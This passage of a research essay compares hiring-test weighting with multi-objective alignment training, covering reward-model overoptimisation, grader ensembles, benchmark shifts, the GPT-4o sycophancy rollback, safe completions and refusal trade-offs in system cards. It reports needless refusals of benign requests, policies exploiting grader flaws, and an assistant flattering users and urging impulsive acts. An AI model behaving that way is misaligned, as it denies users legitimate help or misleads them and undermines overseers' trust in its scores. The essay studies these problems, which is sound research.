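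Later work shows that overoptimisation also occurs outside reinforcement learning. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), performance under direct preference optimisation, which trains no separate reward model, declines in a similar way when the policy moves far from its starting point. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the last. In *MOA* (2025), which trains role-playing agents on several rewards, training on a single reward improved the matching test scores but could substantially lower others.

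### Retrained graders and ensembles

Retraining a grader with only the random seed changed shows how much of its judgement is due to chance. The seed determines a model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained five language models from scratch and turned each into a reward model five times, varying only the seed each time. This produced 25 reward models for each task and model size.

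On new answers like those in their training data, the 25 reward models were almost interchangeable. For helpfulness, the largest models agreed with the human choice 69.2% of the time, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. But when two reward models from different original models each chose the best of 16 answers to a prompt, they picked different answers more than half the time. Each reward model also scored its own picks higher than the others did. Reinforcement learning reduced the agreement further, especially with a weak KL penalty.

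All of these reward models were trained on the same human preferences, so shift cannot explain their disagreement. A policy trained on one of them partly fits chance features of that reward model's training, much as test weights fit chance features of a calibration sample. An accuracy of 69% on held-out judgements does not reveal this problem, because the chance features matter most for answers unlike those in the held-out set.

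Averaging several reward models is an obvious remedy. If each of m reward models has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, then

variance of the average error = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

Averaging five reward models with independent errors reduces the typical error by 55%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the reduction is 23%, and even an unlimited number of models would reduce it by only 29%.

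The experiments fit this pattern. On a summarisation task, Eisenstein and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of many summaries, then used a larger reward model to compare the picks with the starting model's own summaries. The larger model scored the picks higher 85.3% of the time when a single reward model chose them, 87.3% when five versions of the same original model did, and 90% when the five came from different original models, whose errors had less in common.

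All the reward models shared some errors. In the human helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, so the raters showed no preference for lists. After reinforcement learning with three of the five reward models, and with their average, about half the answers were lists. On the summarisation task, training on an ensemble doubled the length of the summaries. When the objective was factual accuracy, training on any of the reward models produced shorter summaries that left out numbers.

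*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble of reward models grows, training on it converges to the policy that is best for the average reward model. That policy is also best for the true reward if the models' errors cancel out, but it is biased if the models share a bias.

This also affects how well a held-out grader can detect overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues judged their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same human preferences and with PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model that had not been trained on them. They found more overoptimisation when PaLM 2 was the judge. Bai and colleagues had earlier split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half, using one to train the policy and the other to evaluate it. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that both reward models were built on models with the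 same pretraining data, so the test may have understated overoptimisation. Lee and colleagues' held-out graders could also understate it if they were trained on similar judgements. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking a finished policy against new human judgements, but the published frontiers for MAESTRO and EvoPref rely on automatic graders.

### New prompts for the same policies

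Guo and colleagues tested EvoPref, their evolutionary method, on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and WildChat, a collection of real users' questions. The search did not use either set. The table compares the results with those on the original tests and with those of ORPO, which trains a single model by gradient descent. EvoPref's safety figures come from its safest add-on. Coverage is the share of 50 prompt groups on which a method is accurate more than 60% of the time.

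| Test | EvoPref | ORPO |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, original adversarial prompts | 93.8% | 89.7% |
| Safe answers, HarmBench | 91.2% | 86.4% |
| Coverage, original benchmarks | 82.5% | 70.0% |
| Coverage, WildChat | 79.8% | 67.1% |

All the figures fall by about three points, and EvoPref keeps its lead. The fall is probably not due to luck in the search, because the search had not used the original adversarial prompts either, and ORPO, which selects from no archive, fell at least as much. Slightly harder prompts would explain both drops, so the cause is probably mostly a shift in the prompts. The fall could also be noise, because with 500 prompts in each test, the difference between two safety rates near 90% has a standard error of about 1.9 points.

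These safety tests measure whether a policy complies with harmful requests, but not whether it refuses harmless ones. A policy that refused every request would score 100% on HarmBench and be useless. Guo and colleagues say that their most cautious add-ons may be less helpful on harmless questions, but they don't report how often a policy with those add-ons refuses such questions. Without that rate, readers can't tell whether the add-ons moved the frontier outwards or only moved the policy along it towards refusal. The yogurt question shows that training can produce needless refusals even when the training grader's scores look good.

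### Reward models that weight several attributes

The closest counterpart to a composite of hiring tests is a reward model that scores an answer on several attributes and adds the scores. The attributes correspond to the tests, and the overall human judgement corresponds to job performance.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, built such a reward model at the chip company NVIDIA. At least three people rated each of 21,362 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The model is trained by regression to predict all five ratings. This training doesn't set the weight of each attribute, so anyone who wants a single score has to choose the weights separately.

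The best weights can change from one dataset to another, as with HelpSteer and its successor, HelpSteer2. Both have the same five attributes, including helpfulness. The table gives the correlation of the other four with helpfulness, which is the equivalent of a hiring test's validity.

| Attribute | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
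| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

With more than 20,000 answers, the standard error of such a correlation is below 0.01, so these changes reflect a shift between the datasets rather than sampling error. HelpSteer's prompts came from business tasks with long documents, while most of HelpSteer2's came from people's conversations with ChatGPT. The newer answers also came from better models, and the raters followed a stricter procedure. Weights fitted to HelpSteer would be too high for coherence and length in HelpSteer2.

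Coherence probably lost predictive value because of range restriction, which is also a problem in hiring. Nearly all the newer answers were coherent, with an average rating of 3.64 out of 4, so the ratings varied less.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, let the weights depend on the prompt. A safety score should count heavily when someone asks about weapons and hardly at all when they want help with algebra. Their model, ArmoRM, works as follows:

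1. It predicts 19 attribute scores for an answer, having learned from eight datasets of ratings.
2. It subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others, chosen so that the result has no correlation with verbosity in a reference dataset.
3. A small neural network reads the prompt and produces 19 weights, none below zero, that add up to 1.
4. The weighted sum is the reward.

The researchers fitted the network in step 3 to ten datasets of preferences between pairs of answers. The network has roughly six million parameters, whereas an employer with five tests has five weights, so it can fit far more noise if the data are limited. Step 2 resembles choosing test weights that make a group difference zero in one sample. Sampling error should be small with a large dataset, but the correlation with length may return when the prompts change or when a policy starts producing answers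 unlike those in the reference data.

On RewardBench, a widely used test in which a reward model must pick the better of two answers, ArmoRM scored 89.0. An ordinary reward model built on the same language model scored 83.6, and the far larger HelpSteer2 model scored 89.3. Some of ArmoRM's gain may come from its additional training data. Wang, Xiong and colleagues don't include fixed weights on the same 19 scores in their main comparison, which is the baseline a hiring researcher would want first.

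### Old reward models on new test items

RewardBench scores might be inflated because developers had compared dozens of reward models on the same 2,985 items. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a new test of 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on it than on the original.

Luck in selection can explain very little of that. At an accuracy of 92%, a score on 2,985 items has a standard error of about 0.5 points. If 100 equally good reward models had independent errors, the highest-scoring one would score only about 1.2 points above its true accuracy.

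Some of the fall is shift, because the new test has a different format and different prompts. It usually requires picking the one correct answer out of four instead of the better of two. A reward model that beats any single wrong answer 92% of the time will beat all three only 78% of the time if its errors are independent, but still 92% of the time if its errors all fall on the same prompts. The new prompts are also harder in some areas than in others. The best reward model in the published ranking scored 96.7 on safety but only 66.3 on following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u".

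Malik and colleagues also suspect that developers had adapted their reward models to the first test. They call this adaptation "metric capture". The reward models that Malik's team trained ranked more consistently across the two tests than other developers' did. Such adaptation can inflate scores much more than picking the luckiest of several finished models can, because developers can also change the training data.

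A reward model that always favoured refusals would get full marks on the new safety items, because each item offers one refusal and three answers that comply, and the refusal is correct. The original RewardBench included requests that an assistant should not refuse, so it could catch the fault that Lee and colleagues found in their training grader.

A reward model that scores well on new items may also still produce a poor policy. Malik and colleagues let 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers on a range of tasks, and the quality of the choices correlated 0.87 with the models' scores on the new test. When they then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, those with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Some of the highest scorers barely improved the policy, because they were built on a different line of language models from the policy or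 had been trained on different prompts. Frick, Li and colleagues had similarly found in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) that, among the best reward models of the time, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after training.

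## Changes of reward mix in deployed assistants

Researchers who publish Pareto frontiers usually combine a few reward models using known weights. Commercial assistants learn from more signals, and their developers rarely explain how a particular mix of them affected the assistant's behavior. OpenAI did so in 2025, after a ChatGPT update made the assistant flatter its users even though it had looked good in testing.

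### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was a model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that staff usually test many small changes separately, then combine them into one model and evaluate it. In reinforcement learning, several weighted reward signals score each answer on qualities such as correctness, safety and how much users like it.

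The April update combined changes to the use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

The update generally did well in offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who got the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone. But nobody had asked them to look for *sycophancy*, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or the users' own interests, and no test required for launch measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

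The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. That night OpenAI changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

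OpenAI initially assessed that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs data probably contributed, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's shorter account from the same week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

Changes that pass separate tests can fail together, as an invented example shows. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan, and the model can reply with candour or flattery. The original reward favours the candid reply by 0.30, and each of three changes cuts this lead by 0.12. With β = 0.1 and a starting model that gives both replies equally often, the best policy chooses flattery 5% of the time under the original reward, 14% after any one change and 65% after all three. Adding the three separate increases to the original rate would give only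 33%.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because OpenAI uses thumbs feedback as one of the measures in such tests, and the update had been trained on a similar signal. As with many published frontiers, the test involved new users but no new grader. The problem was that OpenAI had left an objective out of its measurements. Shrinkage is an unlikely explanation, since users in the trial apparently did like the model, and a larger trial would only have confirmed this more precisely.

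Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the new signal contributed, because the company made several changes at once and published neither the reward weights nor the results of each change alone. Testing every combination of three changes would take eight training runs. It's also unclear from this case how often a new mix goes wrong, because OpenAI explained this mix only after a public failure.

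OpenAI then made sycophancy an objective in its own right. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with the GPT-5 models, reports that OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy on realistic conversations and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score fell 64%, from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's faster model. In early tests with real users, sycophancy became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users, so the improvement held up in live use by OpenAI's own preliminary measure. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the new reward may not explain the whole drop, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the live measurement used a different grader from the one in training.

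### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI also changed how it combines helpfulness and harmlessness for GPT-5. It had trained earlier models either to comply or to refuse, depending on the apparent intent of the request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows that rewording a request could change the response. OpenAI's o3 gave a full answer when a user asked for the electrical specifications needed to ignite a firework compound from a distance, but refused when the user asked for the same information more bluntly.

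The new method, *safe completion*, scores the answer instead of the intent. The reward is

reward = helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. The invented scores for the locked door give 0.27 for full instructions, 0.48 for general advice and 0.10 for a refusal, so training favours the advice. A completely unsafe answer earns nothing, however helpful it is. The product can also select choices that no weighted sum would. If the advice scored only 0.50 for helpfulness and 0.60 for safety, it would lie in a dent in the frontier, but its product of 0.30 would still be the highest.

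The developer still sets the balance through the scoring scales, even though there is no w to choose. If the safety grader gave full instructions 0.6 instead of 0.3, the product of their scores would be 0.54 and they would get the highest reward. OpenAI also changed the scales. Under its new safety policy on illicit acts, the safety score depends on whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, and its helpfulness grader gives credit for a well-explained refusal or a safe alternative.

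Yuan and colleagues isolated the effect of safe completion by training two models that differed only in their safety training. A grading model scored their answers to about 9,000 sensitive prompts from ChatGPT users. Safe completion gave safer answers to dual-use prompts, whose intent is unclear, and about equally safe answers to benign and malicious ones. The grader also scored the helpfulness of safe answers from 1 to 4. Safe completion raised this score slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a full point on malicious ones.

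Much of that last gain follows from the scale. A bare refusal scores 1, a refusal with safety information scores 2, and one with useful alternatives can score 3. Training had also rewarded this kind of improvement, so the human results are more informative. Three to five reviewers compared the answers to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Human judgement | Refusal training | Safe completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
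|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers rated safe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Share of comparisons won on helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

Safe completion keeps its advantage with a different grader, and it does better on both objectives, so the gain is more than a different trade-off on the old frontier. The comparison between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, OpenAI's slower reasoning model, is weaker evidence because the two differ in data, architecture and general ability.

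Unsafe answers also became less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking.

The gains were uneven across topics. In the controlled experiment, safe completion did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit acts, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably mild. OpenAI found that GPT-5's faster model was significantly safer than GPT-4o on illicit advice but significantly less safe on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. Staff who read the sexual exploitation failures judged them low in severity.

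### Needless refusals and harmful answers in 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistants, measures both harmful answers to harmful requests and refusals of benign ones. *Section 8*, an online summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, compares that model with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows rates of harmful responses, calculated from the summary's rates of harmless ones.

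| Model | Harmful answers to harmful requests | Refusals of benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.73% | 0.71% |
| Mythos Preview | 2.16% | 0.06% |

Each model is better on one objective, so the choice between them depends partly on how often users make harmful requests. If 10,000 people asked about sensitive topics and 1% wanted something harmful, Mythos Preview would give between one and two more harmful answers than Opus 4.6 and refuse about 64 fewer benign requests. If half wanted something harmful, Mythos Preview would give about 72 more harmful answers and refuse about 33 fewer benign requests.

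Nearly all of the increase in harmful answers came from questions about illegal and controlled substances. Mythos Preview failed on more than 25% of these, compared with less than 5% for Opus 4.6. Results varied little across the seven languages Anthropic tested, which included Arabic, Hindi and Mandarin Chinese.

Anthropic's system card summaries describe three later models in words. The table draws on the *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026), the September card that covers Mythos 5.1, and the *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026).

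| Model | Compared with | Refusals of benign requests | Harmful answers to single requests | Longer conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | Among the lowest of recent models | Rare | About the same |
| Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5 | Rare | More | About the same |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 | Rare | Slightly more, mainly about illegal substances | Better on biological weapons, worse on surveillance and influence operations |

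Opus 5.5's answers to single requests got worse mainly on illegal substances, so someone who tested only single requests could have missed its decline on surveillance in longer conversations.

The balance is easier to see when the models work as agents. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 helped with benign and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but also refused malicious requests least often. Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the other direction on security-related coding, where Anthropic reports that it refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more benign ones. Both changes look like moves along a Pareto frontier, although the frontier may also have moved because each model had new training.

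A developer can also change the trade-off without retraining. Mythos 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did, and Anthropic largely fixed this by updating the system prompt on its own website. Safety instructions in that prompt also improved how Opus 5 handled harmful requests. Someone who uses the same model through another company's app, without those instructions, may get a different trade-off.

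Separate safeguards also change the balance, because they can deny a user a useful answer even when the underlying model rarely refuses. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two forms of one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic had acknowledged that the safeguards on the previous version, Fable 5.1, would block some benign requests. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sent users of Fable 5 to an older model.

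### When a test set stops being useful

The refusal rate also depends heavily on the test. Opus 4.6 refused 0.71% of harmless requests on Anthropic's standard set, but only 0.04% of harmless requests with rich context, a figure Mowshowitz gives in *Claude Opus 4.6*. He concluded that readers could no longer learn very much from the formal tests.

One reason is *saturation*, meaning nearly every new model gets a nearly perfect score. Suppose two models truly fail on 0.2% and 0.4% of harmful requests. On 1,000 prompts they would fail two and four times on average, and the safer model would do no better than the other in more than a quarter of such tests.

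OpenAI said in August 2025 that its standard test of disallowed content had reached this stage and that it would soon stop publishing the results. It replaced the test with a harder one that uses long conversations modelled on real traffic. Anthropic also added harder tests with Opus 4.6 (*System Card*, 2026). With Mythos Preview it added a category for illegal and controlled substances, which accounted for most of the difference from Opus 4.6.

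Such changes make the tests more informative but prevent direct comparison of scores over time. A lower score on a new set may only reflect harder prompts, as with reward models on RewardBench 2. Both companies compare new models with older ones on the new tests, but these comparisons cover only a few generations. If each of five successive models is half a point less safe than the one before, each difference may fall within the margin of error even though the total loss is 2.5 points.

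The older model in a comparison may also change. OpenAI compared against the latest live versions of its earlier models and warned that their results might differ slightly from those it published at launch.

### Weights and rejected candidates

OpenAI names some of the qualities it rewards but does not give their weights. In the card for Opus 5, Anthropic says only that its later training aims for behaviour that fits the values in Claude's constitution, a document that sets out how the assistant should behave. The card lists no reward signals or weights. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful change in the training section of the November card. His earlier review, *GPT 5.5*, called OpenAI's card for a 2026 model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's.

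Results for the candidates that a developer trained and rejected would be even more useful to outsiders than the weights. A system card reports results for the finished model and usually its predecessors, which are only a few points on the graph. Outsiders can't draw the estimated frontier or calculate proportional achievement from these points, because both require results for the other available options.

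They also can't correct for luck in the choice of model without knowing how many candidates the developer compared and on which prompts. Anthropic evaluates several snapshots of a model during training, and most of its published results come from the final one. If a developer chose the final model using the same prompts whose results it reports in the card, the published rates are probably slightly too good.

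## How far the hiring results apply to alignment training

Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of Pareto-optimal weighting in hiring and in alignment training. The parts of the two problems correspond, though some more closely than others.

| Hiring | Alignment training |
|---|---|
| Test | Reward model, or one attribute score within it |
| Composite | Weighted sum of rewards |
| Applicant | Response |
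| Hiring the top scorers | Making high-scoring responses more likely |
| Supervisor's performance rating | Human or AI judgement of a response |
| Calibration sample | Prompts and graders used to choose the weights |
| Validation sample | New prompts, new graders or both |
| Unit weights | Equal weights on all reward scores |

Alignment training most resembles hiring when a model writes 16 answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest weighted reward, and resembles it less when the developer trains a policy. Choosing among 16 answers is like filling one job from 16 applicants, because the weights decide which answer is chosen but don't change any of the answers.

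The argument for applying the hiring results to language models goes like this:

1. Developers, like employers, choose a trade-off because it looks good on a limited set of measurements.
2. People who choose this way overestimate, on average, what they will get.
3. The size of the overestimate depends on the number of weights and the amount of data, so the hiring figures indicate how large it will be.
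4. New conditions differ from the old ones mainly by chance.
5. Whatever the weights score does not change in response to them.
6. Averages capture what matters about each objective.
7. So a language model's frontier will lose about as much in new conditions as a hiring frontier does.

### Choosing what looks best (premises 1 and 2)

A developer who compares 11 versions of an assistant and keeps the one that scores best is making the same kind of choice as an employer. The proof that the winner's estimate is too high on average requires only that the estimates be unbiased, so it applies whether they come from a sample of prompts or a sample of people.

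Some estimated frontiers are too pessimistic, though. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* estimates the most reward any policy could earn at a given distance from the starting model, using only answers sampled from that model. With 10 or 100 answers per prompt, the estimated frontier is too low, because the best answers are rare and a small sample usually misses them. About a thousand answers per prompt are enough to avoid this. A developer who compares finished policies on test prompts should still expect the results to be too optimistic.

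### A few weights and billions of parameters (premise 3)

With two objectives, the developer chooses only one weight, since the two weights must add up to 1. Test sets often contain thousands of prompts, so overfitting that weight reduces performance on new prompts by almost nothing. Hiring results from small samples and five or more tests overstate the loss in this case.

The hiring formulas don't work for the policy, which has billions of parameters. The model that Lee and colleagues trained has 7 billion parameters, and HH-RLHF has 161,000 training examples. With those numbers, the first step of the *Pareto-Optimal Shrinkage Formula* returns an impossible squared correlation, slightly above 1, whatever the data are. Large models often do well on new data even though they have more parameters than examples, and learning theory doesn't yet explain this well. A developer therefore has to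 measure the loss on new prompts.

Chance also affects the training itself. Training a policy twice on the same data gives two different policies, whereas an employer always gets the same weights from the same sample. Across five random seeds on BeaverTails, the standard deviation of hypervolume was 2% of the average for Lee and colleagues' method and 4% for Panacea. A developer who releases the best of five runs keeps whatever real advantage that run has, but a researcher who presents it as typical exaggerates how good the method is.

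### Many comparisons but few graders (premise 4)

In hiring, sampling error is often severe because samples are small. Developers have far more data, so errors in the grader can easily matter more. Suppose a policy's scores have a standard deviation of 0.30 across prompts, and a grader typically rates the policy 0.05 too high or too low overall. If m graders make independent errors and together score n answers, each to a different prompt, the typical error of the average is

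√(0.05²/m + 0.30²/n)

| Graders | Answers scored | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 0.071 |
| 1 | 3,000 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 12,000 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 3,000 | 0.026 |

Going from 3,000 to 12,000 answers achieves nothing visible, but dividing the same 3,000 among four graders halves the error.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, prove a general version of this. They represent what a developer wants by many separate requirements, which they call proxies. Each proxy consists of a way to score the model, a distribution of examples to score it on, and a threshold for an acceptable average loss. The developer trains on some proxies and hopes that the model will satisfy others it has never met. The *misalignment gap* measures how far this fails:

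gap = average squared excess on all proxies − average squared excess on the training proxies

The excess is the amount by which the model's average loss exceeds the threshold, or zero if the model meets it. To estimate the gap to within ε, a developer needs fresh examples and fresh proxies, each in numbers proportional to 1/ε². In the worst case, the requirement for proxies remains even if the developer knows the model's exact score on each one. Halving the error then takes four times as many proxies, no matter how many examples the developer has.

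Most published frontiers, including the one from Li and colleagues, use thousands of examples but one proxy per objective. Lee and colleagues' check with held-out graders added only one more proxy.

Hiring data have the same two levels, with people grouped within workplaces. Rottman and colleagues had thousands of performance ratings, but all of them came from one organisation. The published range of validities for structured interviews implies that validity varies between workplaces with a standard deviation of about 0.19, roughly twice the sampling error of a study with 100 people. Simulations that vary only the sample therefore overstate the error from a developer's sample of prompts and are irrelevant to grader error. The 2022 revision of the hiring validities is a better parallel for grader error, because the mistake behind it distorted large studies as much as small ones.

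The theorems depend on the strong assumption that someone can draw proxies independently from a distribution that represents what the developer wants. Existing graders often learned from the same human judgements, so five of them may contain much less information than five independent draws. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also leave open how many proxies a developer needs for training, rather than for checking a finished model.

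### A policy that adapts to its grader (premise 5)

Training can produce a language model that scores very well on the weighted objectives but is useless at the task they were meant to measure. An employer only uses weights to choose among people who have already applied. Applicants adapt a little, for instance by rehearsing for interviews, but changing the weights can't create an applicant who excels on the composite score and is useless at the job.

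Suppose the starting model gives a particular worthless answer once in a million times, and the grader has a flaw that makes it score this answer 0.5 above every other. The table shows how common the answer becomes under different methods. The last three rows use the formula for the best policy.

| Method | Frequency of the flawed answer |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Pick at random from the top-scoring 15% | 1 in 150,000 |
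| Keep the best of 16 | 1 in 62,500 |
| Train with β = 0.1 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Train with β = 0.05 | 1 in 46 |
| Train with β = 0.02 | Almost always |

Hiring the top 15% can make any type of applicant at most 6.7 times as common among hires as in the pool, but training can make a type of answer more common without any such limit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, defines the *reward-model generalization gap* as the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training data and on the optimised policy's answers. Hiring studies have no counterpart to the gap that arises from training, so their results are too optimistic for trained policies. The results are a better guide when a developer only picks among answers from an unchanged model.

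Economists have a model for cases where the weights change what they measure. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, consider a designer who weights the items in an AI benchmark and a lab that then decides which abilities to improve. For a single item, the best weight is

weight = value × improvability / (improvability + risk aversion × noise)

Here value is what the item is worth to society, and improvability is how much the score rises for a given amount of spending. If value, improvability and risk aversion are all 1, an item with a noise variance of 0.25 gets a weight of 0.80, and one with a variance of 1 gets 0.50.

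Putting less weight on a noisy item resembles shrinking a noisy estimate, but the reason is different. A risk-averse lab invests less in an ability if bad luck could hide the improvement, and a designer who takes that risk into account puts less weight on the item. If the lab isn't risk-averse, the weight equals the value, however noisy the item is. Ordinary policy training maximises average reward, so it isn't risk-averse, and the result gives developers no reason to put less weight on a noisy reward model.

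Giving a noisy objective less weight could also be harmful. An employer who gives a noisy test less weight is still trying to find good workers, but if a developer gives harmlessness less weight because its grader is noisy, the assistant will learn to put less weight on avoiding harm. It would be better to improve the grader, or to average several graders, and keep the weight on harmlessness unchanged.

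### Averages and rare harms (premise 6)

Average performance and the adverse impact ratio both describe a group of hires, and one bad hire out of 150 barely changes either. An assistant's average harmlessness can hide a failure much worse than one bad hire. Suppose one policy scores 0.80 on every prompt, while another scores 0.81 on 999 prompts out of 1,000 and gives a catastrophic answer that scores zero on the other. The second policy has the higher average, 0.809, so it would beat the first on a frontier.

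Dangerous answers are also hard to find when they are rare. If a policy gives none on 3,000 independent prompts, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 1,000. The hiring results are irrelevant to this problem because they describe losses in averages.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua set a threshold for each requirement, so a high score on one cannot make up for failure on another. They also offer a simpler check for a finished model. A developer draws 120 requirements at random, tests the model on 35 fresh examples of each, and accepts it only if it passes all 120. A model that violates more than 5% of all requirements by more than 0.1 (on a loss scale from 0 to 1) would pass at most 5% of the time. But a good model can fail by chance, especially if its true loss is close to a threshold, and the check doesn't cover harms that nobody thought to include among the requirements.

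### What the hiring results still predict

The conclusion in step 7 therefore fails, because the losses measured in hiring can't tell a developer how much a language model's frontier will lose. The pattern of the losses is more likely to carry over, since it follows from choosing among noisy estimates. Four predictions seem reasonable:

- The estimate will fall more for the objective with more measurement noise relative to its range. In hiring this was usually diversity. In alignment it could be either helpfulness or harmlessness.
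- Each objective's estimate will fall most near the end of the frontier that favours it, even though the policies there keep a large share of what is possible on that objective.
- Rankings will hold up better than scores. In the 2019 simulations by De Corte and colleagues, the optimal systems lost about a third of their achievement on average. Yet in a single applicant pool they still did at least as well as systems designed to reach 75% of the possible range in 70% of cases.
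- More prompts will reduce the loss caused by luck with prompts, but not the loss caused by errors in the grader.

The existing evidence is limited. The harmlessness end of the HH-RLHF frontier fell under new graders, which is consistent with the second prediction, but a systematic fault in the training grader explains the fall at least as well as noise does.

### An experiment to test the predictions

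A test needs a true frontier to compare with, and human judgement doesn't provide one. Artificial data can. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) tests alignment methods on synthetic data with a known Pareto front and finds that existing methods consistently fail to reach it. A similar experiment could test the predictions from hiring:

1. Take one large reward model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and treat their scores as the truth. These are the gold graders.
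2. Use the gold graders' judgements to train ten smaller graders for each objective. Build each on a different pretrained model and give each its own sample of judgements. Use five per objective for training policies and hold back the other five.
3. In one half of the experiment, reverse a random quarter of the helpfulness judgements before training the smaller graders. In the other half, reverse a quarter of the harmlessness judgements.
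4. Collect a fixed list of 64 answers to each of several thousand prompts. For a fixed list, the formula for the best policy can be calculated exactly, so it gives both the true frontier from the gold graders and the policies that each pair of smaller graders would choose.
5. Train real policies with the same pairs of smaller graders. These policies can produce answers that are not on the list.
6. For each pair, keep the policies that look Pareto-optimal on 200 prompts. Score them again on new prompts, first with the same graders, then with the held-back graders and finally with the gold graders.

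All graders' scores need the same spread, because random reversals also flatten a grader's scores, which would lower its effective weight. Each objective's loss has to be divided by that objective's range on the gold frontier, because reward units are arbitrary.

If the reversed judgements are moved from one objective to the other, the larger loss should move with them. If it doesn't, the main finding from hiring probably doesn't apply to language models. The fixed list resembles an applicant pool, so comparing steps 4 and 5 would show how much of the loss comes from policies adapting to their graders. Comparing the results for new prompts with those for new graders would test the fourth prediction.

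With Lee and colleagues' method, producing the experiment's ten frontiers would take only about 90 GPU hours, not counting the graders. The experiment's main weakness is that its gold graders are models. It would measure shrinkage and adaptation, but it couldn't show what happens when real people have different standards from the people who trained the graders.

### Practices worth adopting, and the case against each

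Both fields support judging the final choice on fresh data. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's guarantees hold only for a model that the developer fixed before the evaluation began. If the developer changes the model because of the results, the next evaluation needs new data or an analysis that accounts for the change. Developers can usually get new prompts, but a small employer may not have enough employees to set some aside for testing. If a firm with 200 employees sets aside 60, and a sixth of them belong to the minority group, the standard error of d in the test group is about 0.35, which is too large to confirm or rule out most of the differences that matter. Such a firm would do better to use all its data with a shrinkage formula, or to rely on published statistics.

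Confidence intervals around the frontier show which differences are too small to act on, and Liu and Molinari's method covers every point on the frontier at once. But intervals that ignore grader error can give false confidence. With 3,000 prompts and the standard deviation of 0.30 used above, an ordinary 95% interval for one policy extends only about 0.01 on either side, whereas the grader's error was 0.05. The interval must also reflect variation between graders, and estimating that takes more than a couple of them. A standard 95% interval extends 12.7 standard errors in each direction with two graders and 2.8 with five.

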